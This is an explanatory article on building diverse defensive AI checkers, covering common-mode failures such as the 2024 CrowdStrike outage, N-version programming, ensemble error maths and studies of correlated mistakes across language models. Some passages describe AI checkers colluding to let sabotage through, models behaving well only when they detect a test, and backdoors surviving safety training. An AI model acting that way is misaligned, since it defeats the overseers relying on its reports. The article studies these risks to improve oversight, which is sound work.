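# Building diversity into defensive AI systems

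## What are diverse AI defences, and what failure are they meant to prevent?

Defensive AI systems find, block or report attacks, software flaws or misbehaviour, including misbehaviour by other AI systems. A diverse defence uses several such systems that differ by design, for example in which company built them or what data they learned from. The purpose is to avoid common-mode failure, in which a single cause makes several safeguards fail at once. Engineers worried about common-mode failure long before AI. It can happen without an attacker, as it did in one of the costliest examples in computer security.

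### The outage of July 2024

CrowdStrike is an American security company whose main product, the Falcon sensor, runs on customers' computers and monitors them for signs of intrusion. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent its Windows sensors a small file of new detection rules, and machines that loaded the file crashed. The company withdrew it 78 minutes later, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that 8.5 million devices were affected. These were less than one per cent of all Windows machines, but many belonged to firms that run critical services. *The CrowdStrike Outage and Market-Driven Brittleness* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2024) reports that airlines cancelled nearly 7,000 flights and emergency call systems went down.

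The fault arose because a definitions file gave the new type of rule 21 input fields, while the code on the sensor supplied only 20. Earlier rules had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the twenty-first field, so the sensor never had to read it. One of the rules of 19 July required the sensor to read that field, and it read past the end of its data. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where such an error crashes the whole machine. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the company's program for catching bad rules before release also assumed 21 inputs, so it missed the error.

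Diversity would have limited the damage in some places. Mac and Linux machines kept working, and an airline with a second vendor's product on half its check-in desks would have kept those desks running. Installing two vendors' products on the same machine would not have helped, because a crash caused by either one stops both. A more varied set of AI models inside the sensor would not have helped either, because the faulty rules were separate from those models, which stopped when the machine crashed. Releasing the update in stages would have been a simpler remedy. Raghavan and Schneier argue that the update would not have become a major failure if CrowdStrike had released it to one per cent of users, then ten per cent, then everyone. The company has since moved to staged releases.

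### Checkers and their ancestry

The Falcon sensor contains defensive AI in the form of machine-learning models that identify threats on the customer's machine. Cloudflare, which relays traffic for many websites, runs a model that scores every request on its network for signs that a bot sent it, and customers block traffic based on the score. AI developers also use models to check other models. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, one model grades another's answers against written principles, and developers use the grades to train the second model.

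Each of these is a checker, a model or program that judges whether something is dangerous or wrong. A checker can make two kinds of error, a miss, when it judges a real threat safe, and a false alarm, when it judges something safe to be a threat.

When the checker is a large language model, its lineage matters. A model's lineage is the base model and training history from which it descends. A base model is a model after its first, general training on a very large body of data. Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a base model to a task or a manner of behaving, and distillation is the training of one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Two products with different names and owners can share most of their lineage, and a checker can share most of its lineage with the model it checks. Dung and Mai (2025) note in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that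 AI feedback works even when developers fine-tune the grader and the graded model from the same starting model. This is convenient for developers, but any flaw in the starting model could then appear in both the grader and the model it grades.

Dung and Mai also use arithmetic to show why shared causes of failure matter so much. A single safeguard that fails one time in a hundred leaves a risk of 0.01. Ten independent safeguards that each fail one time in ten all fail together with probability 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If the ten always fail together, the risk is 0.1, and nine of them add no protection.

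Even a small overlap in how safeguards fail can greatly weaken the stack. Suppose that ten safeguards each fail one time in ten, and that a tenth of each one's failures come from a single cause that defeats all ten. That cause then defeats the whole stack one time in a hundred (0.1 × 0.1), so the ten together are no better than one safeguard that fails one time in a hundred. Adding an eleventh with the same weakness would not reduce that risk. This is why Dung and Mai think that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails more often, but on different occasions, to a more reliable one that fails when the others do. They compared seven alignment techniques (methods for making AI systems behave as intended) against seven general ways of failing, and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of them.

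### Five kinds of diversity

Many of the ideas for making checkers differ come from safety engineering. In *Mitigating potential deviations*, their guidance for makers of self-driving vehicles, Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov recommend varying the development tools, model architectures and training data, and having separate teams build and test each model. The proposals for defensive AI can be summarised as five differences between checkers.

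| What differs | Shared cause that the difference should remove |
|---|---|
| Developer | One company's errors in safety training, testing or release, or a break-in or dishonest insider there |
| Training data | Gaps and mistakes in one body of data, or examples that an attacker planted in it |
| Architecture (the model's internal design) | Weaknesses that come with a design, such as inputs that fool one type of network |
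| Generation (older and newer models) | Faults that entered with one round of training or one release |
| Narrow specialism | The broad training that general-purpose models have in common, and the weaknesses that come with it |

Using models from different developers is the easiest kind of diversity to buy, but it is the hardest to interpret because the models may still have a lot in common. The second company may have collected much the same public text as the first, trained its model on the outputs of the first company's model, or fine-tuned an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) that the first company released. In each case, the buyer's two models are not fully independent checkers.

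Differences in training data more directly affect what a model does and does not learn. Bloomfield and colleagues cite studies from the 1990s in which researchers made character-recognition networks fail differently by planning how they trained each one. The studies offered little practical advice on how to do this efficiently. They also found that it matters whether two networks give the same wrong answer or different ones. Different wrong answers at least produce a disagreement that someone can investigate.

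Diverse channels can differ even in the physical principle they use to measure something. Bloomfield and colleagues describe an experimental vehicle, a converted golf cart, that measured distance with a pair of cameras and with lidar, which uses laser pulses. A majority vote cannot settle a disagreement between two channels, so the engineers trusted the lidar more and used the cameras to check it.

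Two generations of the same software can fail at the same moment, though in different ways, if both read the same faulty file. This happened at Cloudflare on 18 November 2025, when a change to database permissions caused a query to return duplicate rows, and the file that lists the inputs to the company's bot-scoring model doubled in size. The traffic software had room for 200 inputs. The model normally used about 60, but the bad file held more than 200. Cloudflare was then moving customers from an old version of the traffic software to a new one, so both were running. As Cloudflare (2025) recounts, the new version crashed and returned error pages, while the old one stayed up but gave every request a score of zero, which set off false alarms at sites that blocked bots. Cloudflare now falls back, where possible, on the last configuration known to work, a repair that does not rely on diversity.

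Specialist models have a similar weak point in the component that assigns their work. In a trial with a radio-controlled car, Bloomfield and colleagues used one model to classify the track as straight or corner and then hand the steering to a model trained for that case. In early offline tests, this arrangement did much better than a single model, but the first model sometimes picked the wrong specialist. A defence that routes each suspicious file to a specialist checker also depends on the router choosing correctly.

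None of the five differences makes failures independent, and Bloomfield and colleagues warn against assuming otherwise. Experiments with conventional software, repeated for NASA, the nuclear industry and others, found that separately written programs fail together more often than they would by chance. One explanation is that some problems are hard, so people working separately make similar mistakes on them.

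### Who has argued for diversity, and why

The argument entered computer security through a dispute about Microsoft. In 2003 Dan Geer and six other security specialists published *CyberInsecurity*, a report on the dangers of a software monoculture, in which many users depend on the same product or on products that fail alike. Windows then made up 94 per cent of the consumer client software sold in the United States. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) cited Nimda and Slammer, two worms that had spread very quickly because nearly every machine had the same vulnerabilities.

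Their central distinction is between redundancy and diversification. Redundancy means having spares, which protects well against random faults but does little against an attack that can reach every copy, because the spare has the same flaw as the original. Diversification means having different kinds of machine, as a farmer plants more than one crop against blight. They proposed that no operating system should exceed half of the installed base in any critical industry or in government. Events in 2024 suggest that setting the limit industry by industry was sensible, because a product on fewer than one in a hundred Windows machines could still ground airlines.

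Geer lost his job at the consultancy @Stake after the report appeared, according to CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006). Three years after the report, Microsoft announced that Windows Vista would scramble its code so that copies of the same system would look different to a virus or worm. This provides some diversity, but every copy still comes from one vendor and contains that vendor's design errors.

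One serious objection to Geer's position is that diversity multiplies the number of distinct attacks that can succeed somewhere, as the computer scientists Fred Schneider and Kenneth Birman observed. Roslyn Layton, who quotes them in a defence of large security vendors written after the CrowdStrike outage, adds that more vendors could mean more frequent breaches. Whether the objection holds depends on what the attacker needs. A mixed fleet of machines helps a spy who wants a foothold anywhere in a company, since every additional product brings its own flaws, but it hinders a worm that has to spread everywhere. Similarly, diverse checkers help the defender if an attack must get past all of them, because each one that fails differently is another obstacle, but if each guards a different entrance, the attacker can choose the weakest.

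Eric Drexler applied the idea to advanced AI in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), where he pictures many differing AI services instead of one general agent, partly because differing systems would find it harder to collude. Hector Zenil of King's College London and his co-authors propose a more radical version in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão et al., *PNAS Nexus*, 2026). They start from the claim that perfect alignment is mathematically impossible. One can construct an AI agent whose behaviour settles down only if a given computer program eventually stops. Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can tell whether an arbitrary program will stop, so none can tell whether an arbitrary agent will settle down.

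Researchers argue that because forced alignment is out of reach, developers should build agents with deliberately different objectives to keep one another in check. One agent might follow rules, another maximise welfare and a third seek truth. They call this agentic neurodivergence. According to King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026), no single system would be allowed to dominate, and others could counterbalance one that began to do harm.

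The proof supports a weaker claim than this, that no single procedure works for every conceivable agent. Engineers can still establish useful facts about a particular agent. *Supplementary Information of Neurodivergent Influenceability in Agentic AI* also concludes that steering an AI system is impossible for the same reason, which would seem to count against steering by other AI systems too. The supplement adds that the chance of every agent turning harmful falls exponentially as their number grows. This repeats the one-in-ten-billion calculation, along with its assumption that the agents are independent and have objectives that do not overlap.

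The paper's experiment tests something narrower. The researchers ran ten ethical debates in two settings and analysed 1,029 comments. In one setting, commercial models such as ChatGPT debated while a human expert tried to provoke them. In the other, open models debated, and two of them, Mistral-OpenOrca and TinyLlama, acted as the provocateurs. The open models changed their positions more often and expressed a wider spread of views, with more than twelve clusters of meaning compared with at most five for the commercial models.

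The paper takes this variety as a sign of resilience. But the open models faced two provocateurs and the commercial models only one. An earlier version, *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025), gives this difference as the likely reason for some of the extra variability. It also suggests that similarities among the commercial models may come from biases in shared training data. More importantly, the debates measured variety of opinion and did not test whether one agent could stop another from doing damage. It is also doubtful that a checker should be easy to influence, since an attacker could influence it too.

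*The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) argues for using diverse groups of AI agents to make scientific breakthroughs, provided the agents also work well together. The same condition applies to defence.

### Honest mistakes and bad motives

Defenders can fail together for two different reasons. The first is that all the checkers make the same unintentional mistake, even though each works as its makers intended. For example, three models may all pass a flawed program because none has learned to recognise that type of flaw. Bloomfield and colleagues are concerned with this kind of failure. Geer's monoculture is another example, since the attacker exploits a flaw that nobody meant to leave. People can measure the danger, at least roughly, by testing the checkers on a set of known threats and counting how often they miss the same ones.

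In the second case, the checkers recognise the threat but let it through because they share an aim that their owners do not. A model that reviews another model's code might see sabotage in it and report nothing. Drexler's argument about collusion and Zenil's proposal both address this danger. Zenil's proposal varies the agents' goals more than their knowledge. Counting shared errors is a poor way to assess this danger, because a model with a hidden aim may behave well whenever it detects a test.

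Dung and Mai cite an experiment that shows how a shared flaw could go unnoticed. Evan Hubinger and colleagues studied language models with a backdoor, a hidden tendency to misbehave only when the prompt contains a particular trigger, and found that standard safety training could fail to remove it. Suppose two companies fine-tuned their checkers from the same base model, which had such a backdoor, and it survived in both. The checkers might make quite different mistakes on every ordinary test, and so look diverse, but both would misbehave when someone supplied the trigger.

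## Why do varied members strengthen an ensemble, and does this hold for pretrained models?

An ensemble combines the outputs of several models into one result. Its members make up for one another's failures only if they fail on different inputs. For two checkers, a formula shows how much protection is lost when their failures overlap.

### The joint miss rate of two checkers

Suppose a defender runs checkers A and B on the same inputs and stops anything either flags. A misses a share p₁ of all threats, and B misses a share p₂. A threat gets through only if both miss it.

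To find how often both miss, write 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. The product of the two checkers' numbers is 1 only when both miss, so the average of that product is the joint miss rate. It equals p₁p₂ plus the covariance of the two numbers, which measures how far they rise and fall together. The correlation ρ is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, and a number that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)). Therefore:

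joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

If checkers A and B each miss 10 per cent of threats and the correlation between their misses (ρ) is zero, 1 per cent of threats get past both. If ρ is 0.4, that share rises to 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.09 = 0.046, or 4.6 per cent. B is still worth having, because it catches 54 per cent of the threats that A misses, though an independent B would catch 90 per cent.

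*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) applies this formula to the filters that protect language models and notes two limits. The formula holds only when both checkers see the same input, but many real systems run their checkers in sequence, and a checker that rewrites a prompt changes what the next one receives. Correlations are also hard to compare between pairs of checkers with different miss rates. If A misses 10 per cent of threats and B misses 1 per cent, ρ cannot exceed about 0.3. Although 0.3 looks like a mild correlation, at that value A misses every threat that B misses, so adding A to B catches no more threats.

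### Programs written by separate people

In N-version programming, which dates from the 1970s, several teams separately write a program from the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. The method's proponents hoped that the teams would make different mistakes.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested this hope statistically. They asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked from the same specification, in the same programming language, and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every program. Knight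 and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, whereas independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed together. Drawing the programs from two universities did not help much, since every shared fault that Knight and Leveson analysed involved programs from both.

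Some of these faults came from gaps in the students' mathematics. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one student forgot one of the two cases. The same mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs.

Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, not that it is useless. They advised against relying on it where lives were at stake until more evidence was available. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) reports that another group later found far fewer shared failures after improving the programmers' training and keeping the specification stable.

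### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Almeida and colleagues also summarise the two mathematical models that explain such results. In the first, by Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee, inputs differ in difficulty, so each has its own probability of making a randomly chosen program fail. If p is the average of these probabilities, two programs can fail independently on each input and still fail together more often than p² overall, because both are more likely to fail on the hard inputs.

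Checkers work the same way. Suppose a checker misses 4 per cent of ordinary threats, which make up nine tenths of the total, and 64 per cent of the hard threats that make up the rest. Its overall miss rate is 10 per cent. Two such checkers both miss 0.9 × 0.04² + 0.1 × 0.64² = 0.042, or 4.2 per cent, of threats. This is close to the 4.6 per cent in the earlier example, even though it involves no copying, no common supplier and no contact between the checkers' makers. In general, the excess of the joint miss rate over p² equals the variance of the difficulty.

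Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model to programs from different development processes, which may find different inputs hard. The excess is then the covariance between the two kinds of difficulty, and it can be negative. If checker B had the same miss rates as A but struggled with a different tenth of the threats, only 0.64 per cent of threats would get past both, fewer than if their misses were independent. This is the strongest theoretical argument for deliberate diversity, but it sets a demanding standard because the checkers must differ in what they find hard.

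### Programs written by language models

Language models have made it easier to repeat the old experiments. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave Knight and Leveson's specification to 23 models run through five coding tools, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Each model wrote the program in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the entry test, and 27 of those made no errors in a million trials.

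Among the rest, at least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 that independence predicts. The most common fault was again geometric. Two of the launch conditions depend on the smallest circle that contains three points, but many programs computed the circle that passes through all three, which is much too large when the triangle is long and flat.

Switching to another company's coding tool reduced the overlap in failures only slightly. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, the failures coincided exactly in 34 of 52 pairs (65%) made with the same tool and in 87 of 158 pairs (55%) made with different tools.

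Ron and colleagues nevertheless recommend the method, because a majority vote among three programs failed 131 times per million on average, compared with 387 for a single program. This comparison needs some care because one very bad program produced more than half of all the single-program failures, and any two sound programs can outvote it. Voting did much less to correct the shared mistake. The worst trios still failed 419 times per million, probably because at least two of their members had confused the circles.

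A broader study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), points the same way. It tested twelve models on 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. A majority vote among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44 per cent of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, that proportion fell below 30 per cent.

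The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the prompt. Nogueira and colleagues also read the faulty code and found that programs failing different tests often contained the same underlying error. Counting joint failures can therefore make two models look more different than they are.

Almeida and colleagues used a less strict arrangement, in which a pair of programs fails only if both are wrong. They tested 14 models on three older programming problems and found that pairs were more reliable than single programs, especially pairs from different sources. The size of the gain depended on the problem, the language and the settings used to generate the code.

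All three studies examine how models write programs, so they are indirect evidence about how models check them. A model that writes a flaw into its own code might still detect it in other code. But the evidence makes independent errors an implausible starting assumption for language models, as it was for students.

### When disagreement lowers the error

Many checkers give a score instead of a verdict, and a defender can average the scores. An exact rule covers this case. In 1994 Krogh and Vedelsby, in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, showed that:

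squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − disagreement

Disagreement here means the average squared distance between the members' outputs and their mean.

Suppose the true severity of a software flaw is 6 on a ten-point scale, and two checkers score it 5 and 9. Their squared errors are 1 and 9, which average 5. Their mean score is 7, and each score is 2 away from it, so their disagreement, measured as the average squared distance from the mean, is 4. The squared error of the mean score is the average squared error minus the disagreement, or 5 − 4 = 1.

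If they instead score it 7 and 9, each is as accurate as before, with squared errors of 1 and 9, but both scores are too high. The mean is 8, the disagreement drops to 1, and the ensemble's squared error rises to 4. That is below the members' average of 5, as averaging guarantees it can never be above it, but it is still higher than the better checker's squared error of 1.

A defender can compute disagreement among an ensemble's members without knowing the right answers, which makes it useful for finding doubtful cases. High disagreement always means a high average error among the members. Low disagreement is less informative, because members with the same bias agree even when they are wrong.

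The rule also shows why disagreement doesn't help if it comes from making the members worse. If retraining changes the checkers' scores from 5 and 9 to 4 and 10, the disagreement rises from 4 to 9, but the members' average error rises from 5 to 10, so the ensemble's error is still 1. Krogh and Vedelsby found a similar trade-off when they trained five small networks and withheld different examples from each one to make them differ. With a fifth of the examples withheld from each, the ensemble did only about as well as one whose members had all the data.

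Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, extended the rule to many other measures of error, including cross-entropy, the usual measure for models that output probabilities. They split the members' average error into bias and variance. Variance is the part that changes with the particular training set or other accidents of training, and bias is the part that remains when those accidents average out. Apart from noise that no model can remove, the result is:

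expected error = average bias + average variance − diversity

More diversity lowers an ensemble's error only if bias and variance stay the same. In one test on images of handwritten digits, Wood and colleagues found that an ensemble of small networks was more diverse than an ensemble of larger ones but had a higher error, because each of the larger networks was much more accurate.

Wood and colleagues proved that when ensemble members give yes-or-no verdicts and the majority decides, the effect of diversity always depends on the right answers, and it can be harmful. For example, if three independent checkers each have a 40 per cent chance of catching a particular threat, a majority of them will catch it only 35 per cent of the time.

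### Strong networks gain less from being different

Classical ensemble methods were developed with weak models such as small decision trees, which make many errors that other members can correct. In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) asked whether encouraging diversity among members also helps large neural networks. A deep ensemble usually averages the predictions of several copies of one network, each trained from a different random starting point. Abe and colleagues trained 574 ensembles to classify images, adding a training term that rewarded or penalised disagreement among the members.

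Rewarding disagreement improved 73 per cent of the ensembles of small networks. It made 61 per cent of the ensembles of large networks worse and did not significantly change another 29 per cent. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the strongest reported reward for disagreement lowered accuracy from 71.5 to 70.2 per cent. Penalising disagreement left most of the large-network ensembles as good as before or better, although it would be expected to make them worse.

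Strong models are usually right and confident, so most of the disagreement that training adds falls on answers that were already correct, where any disagreement hurts performance. Training cannot target only the models' mistakes because nobody knows in advance where those will be. In a defensive system that acts on any single alarm, this would probably cause more false alarms.

Abe and colleagues then tested diversity that doesn't weaken the individual members. They drew more than 1,000 ensembles from a pool of 304 trained networks. Among ensembles whose members were equally good, those that mixed different designs did slightly better than those that repeated one design. But the best ensembles consisted of the strongest networks, even though these gave nearly identical predictions.

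*No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Raphael Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues, 2022) examined more varied training methods. Abe and colleagues cite it as finding only modest gains from mixing designs and training procedures. They also cite it as an exception to their general pessimism, because additional training data can make diversity helpful. This suggests that a defender should care more about the models' training data than about their designs or training procedures.

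These experiments measured average accuracy on images that no attacker had chosen. A defender may accept slightly lower average accuracy in return for fewer shared blind spots, and Wood and colleagues cite earlier studies in which diverse ensembles resisted adversarial attacks. The results of Abe and colleagues are a good reason not to train strong checkers to disagree for its own sake, but they do not show whether a defender should add a strong checker from another source.

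### What shared pretraining changes

If ensemble members share most of their pretraining data, several assumptions behind the classical results no longer hold.

*Generating Accurate and Diverse Members of a Neural-network Ensemble* describes a 1990 proof by Lars Kai Hansen and Peter Salamon that an ensemble's expected error on an input falls to zero as the number of networks grows, provided that the networks err independently and are wrong less than half the time. A type of attack that is missing from the members' shared training data can break both conditions. Every member is then likely to miss the attack for the same reason, and adding similar models only adds votes for the wrong answer.

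The model of Eckhardt and Lee also becomes too optimistic when AI models share pretraining data. It treats each program as a separate draw from all the programs that might have been written, so only the difficulty of the input links their failures. Two AI models with the same pretraining data are not separate draws, because any gap or error in the data affects both. In *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, the software engineer Martyn Thomas (2026) compares them to programmers who learned their trade in much the same way and therefore overlook the same things.

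In Wood and colleagues' terms, averaging cancels variance, but it reduces bias only when the members come from sufficiently different families. A gap in the shared data behaves like bias because repeating the later stages of training doesn't change it. New random starting points or a different fine-tuning set may make members disagree often without removing the gap.

The two-checker formula and Krogh and Vedelsby's rule are identities, so they hold however the members came about. They let a defender measure dependence between checkers instead of assuming independence, which Bloomfield and colleagues recommend wherever experimental data exist. Measurement works well for checkers that miss one threat in ten but becomes impractical for very reliable ones, as Butler and Finelli argued about safety-critical programs at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical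 Software Reliability*. If two checkers each miss one threat in 10,000 and fail independently, both will miss the same threat about once in 100 million, and a defender would need several hundred million test threats to confirm that rate.

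## How often do models from different developers make the same mistakes?

Most measurements of how often language models fail together use exam questions, because leaderboards publish every model's answer to every question and anyone can compare them.

### Agreement when both models are wrong

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on three datasets. The first contained 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, most with ten options, from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. The second contained 71 models' answers to 14,042 four-option questions from HELM, a Stanford leaderboard that includes many proprietary models. For the third, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and the researchers rated a quarter of the 1,800 pairings themselves for comparison.

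For each pair of models, the study counted how often both picked the same wrong answer on the exam questions that both got wrong. Excluding right answers matters because any two good models agree on most of them. If models chose among the wrong options at random, a pair would agree 33 per cent of the time on HELM and 13 per cent on Hugging Face. The averages were 60 per cent on HELM and 42 per cent on Hugging Face. Every pair on Hugging Face agreed more often than the random rate, as did 97.5 per cent of pairs on HELM.

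Some defenders have a person review the cases where their models disagree. For them, these percentages are the share of joint mistakes that nobody would notice. They do not measure how often both models are wrong.

Kim and colleagues then ran regressions, which estimate how much each characteristic of a pair changes its agreement while the others stay fixed.

| Characteristic of the pair | Hugging Face | HELM | Résumés |
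|---|---|---|---|
| Same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points | no clear effect |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 points | no data | no data |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.6 points | +0.09 in correlation |

On HELM, accuracy mattered about six times as much as a shared company in predicting how often two models made the same mistake. A defender who buys the best model from each of two companies should therefore expect them, when both are wrong, to make the same mistake more often than two mediocre models would, although the mediocre models would be wrong more often overall.

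Some pairs of models gave matching wrong answers much more often than average. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, picked the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both missed. The researchers knew of no published connection between the two models.

### Adjusting for accuracy

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure that uses all the answers and corrects for accuracy. They call it CAPA, for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement:

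CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models would give the same answer if each sampled its answer from the probabilities it assigns to the options. Chance agreement is the agreement expected from two unrelated models with the same accuracies as the first two. If the models are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂ on questions with k options, chance agreement is p₁p₂ + (1−p₁)(1−p₂)/(k−1), because unrelated models spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options.

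For example, two models that each answer 80 per cent of four-option questions correctly would agree on about 65 per cent of them by chance (0.64 for both being right, plus 0.04/3 for both choosing the same wrong option). If they actually agree on 75 per cent, their CAPA is 0.28, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. On two sets of hard questions, the models' mistakes were more alike in the more accurate groups.

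The researchers also tested how this similarity affects a model that checks another's work. Nine models marked other models' written answers without an answer key, and all nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for those models' accuracy. For example, the large version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 passed 71 per cent of the answers from a small Qwen2.5 and 67 per cent of those from Meta's Llama 3.1, although Llama had scored 51 per cent on the multiple-choice version of the questions and the small Qwen 41. Choosing a checker from another company does not remove this bias if the two models are alike.

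Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The three models' errors correlated at between 0.74 and 0.82. Spiro puts the usual figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3 and concludes that the models act like a single forecaster with random variation.

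These correlations are weaker evidence of shared mistakes than they appear. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no, so the shared outcome pushes both models' errors on a question in the same direction. Suppose two forecasters independently pick random numbers between 0 and 1, and half of the questions turn out yes. The outcome has a variance of 1/4 and each forecast a variance of 1/12, so the correlation between their errors is (1/4)/(1/4 + 1/12), or 0.75, which matches the reported figures. The comparison with humans helps only if the human figures come from similar yes-or-no questions. The résumé ratings have a milder form of the same problem, since an unusual human rating shifts every model's error the same way.

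### Shared weakness or hard questions?

Both exam studies treat all questions as equally hard. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows how much the results depend on that assumption. It reuses data from the study by Kim and colleagues, which Nikhil Garg also worked on.

Suppose two models each answer 70 per cent of questions correctly. If their results were independent, both would be right on 49 per cent of questions and both wrong on 9 per cent, so their results would match on 58 per cent. Now suppose that each model gets 95 per cent right on an easy half of the questions and 45 per cent right on a hard half. Both models still score 70 per cent overall. But even if their results are independent within each half, they match on 90.5 per cent of the easy questions and 50.5 per cent of the hard ones, or 70.5 per cent of all questions.

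If models matched on 68 per cent of questions, a researcher who treated all questions as equally hard would report 10 points more agreement than expected. Allowing for differences in difficulty would change that to 2.5 points less than expected. This applies Eckhardt and Lee's argument about separately written programs to exams.

To allow for difficulty in real data, Jo and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing:

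probability that model j gets item i right = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

Here θ is the model's ability, d is how easy the item is, and a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which converts any number into a probability. The researchers fitted these values, subtracted each predicted probability from the actual result, and checked whether the remainders were still correlated across models. They treated each answer option as a separate item, so a tempting wrong answer became an item that is hard to reject.

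When the analysis assumed constant difficulty, the remainders correlated strongly, much as the earlier studies would suggest. When it let difficulty vary, the correlations shrank substantially on both leaderboards, and some became slightly negative.

That result does not rule out shared weaknesses in the models. Nobody knows in advance how hard each question is, so the method infers difficulty from the models' own results, and a question that every model misses looks hard whatever the reason. Similarly, if a teacher skipped a chapter, the questions on it would look hard based on that class's results, and only pupils from another school could show that they were not.

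Jo and colleagues showed this with OpenAI's models on HELM. These models probably share much of their design and training, but when the researchers fitted the method to them alone, it found almost no excess correlation. The correlation among the OpenAI models appeared as the researchers added other companies' models, some of which could answer the questions that had seemed hard. Similarly, 40 closely related programs that predicted people's incomes looked independent until the researchers added programs of other types.

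HELM's low correlations therefore have two possible explanations. The models' errors may be close to independent once question difficulty is taken into account, or the models may all be so similar that their shared weaknesses are counted as difficulty. A more detailed statistical model cannot show which explanation is right. Jo and colleagues prove that for any pattern of right and wrong answers, some set of hidden traits makes the answers look independent, so researchers have to decide what counts as difficulty on grounds other than how well the statistical model fits the data.

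The Hugging Face data are less ambiguous. When Jo and colleagues allowed for two kinds of ability instead of one, the models fell into two clusters that matched their developer and model family, not their skill in particular subjects. The researchers conclude that these models share some weaknesses because of their origins.

Goel and colleagues had also considered difficulty, and dismissed it because similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. Their result suggests that difficulty does not explain why similarity rises with capability, but it leaves open how much of the overall similarity comes from some questions being harder than others.

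When both checkers miss a threat, the remedy depends on the reason. If the threat is hard for any model, the defender needs a stronger checker. If the checkers miss it because of something their training has in common, a checker trained differently might catch it, even if it is weaker overall.

### Models released in 2026

Using models from different companies, rather than one, only slightly reduces the correlation between their errors. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models from nine companies, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a mix of general tests, error correlations averaged 0.53 between models from the same company and 0.46 between models from different companies. On a harder set of questions, the averages were 0.40 and 0.38.

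Even a larger fall in error correlation may do little to reduce how often two models are both wrong. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had 15 open-weight models from five families judge whether claims were true. Some verdicts came from probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its written answer. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families cut the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another type of probe, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent.

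The two-checker formula explains why. If each model accepts 20 per cent of false claims, cutting the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the joint rate from 9.8 to 8.2 per cent. If the new pair is also slightly less accurate, and each model accepts 22 per cent, the joint rate rises to 9.3 per cent. Joint rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 per cent, so a defender will learn much more by testing particular pairs than by looking at who made them. Gorbett and colleagues also cite a panel of nine frontier judges that provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

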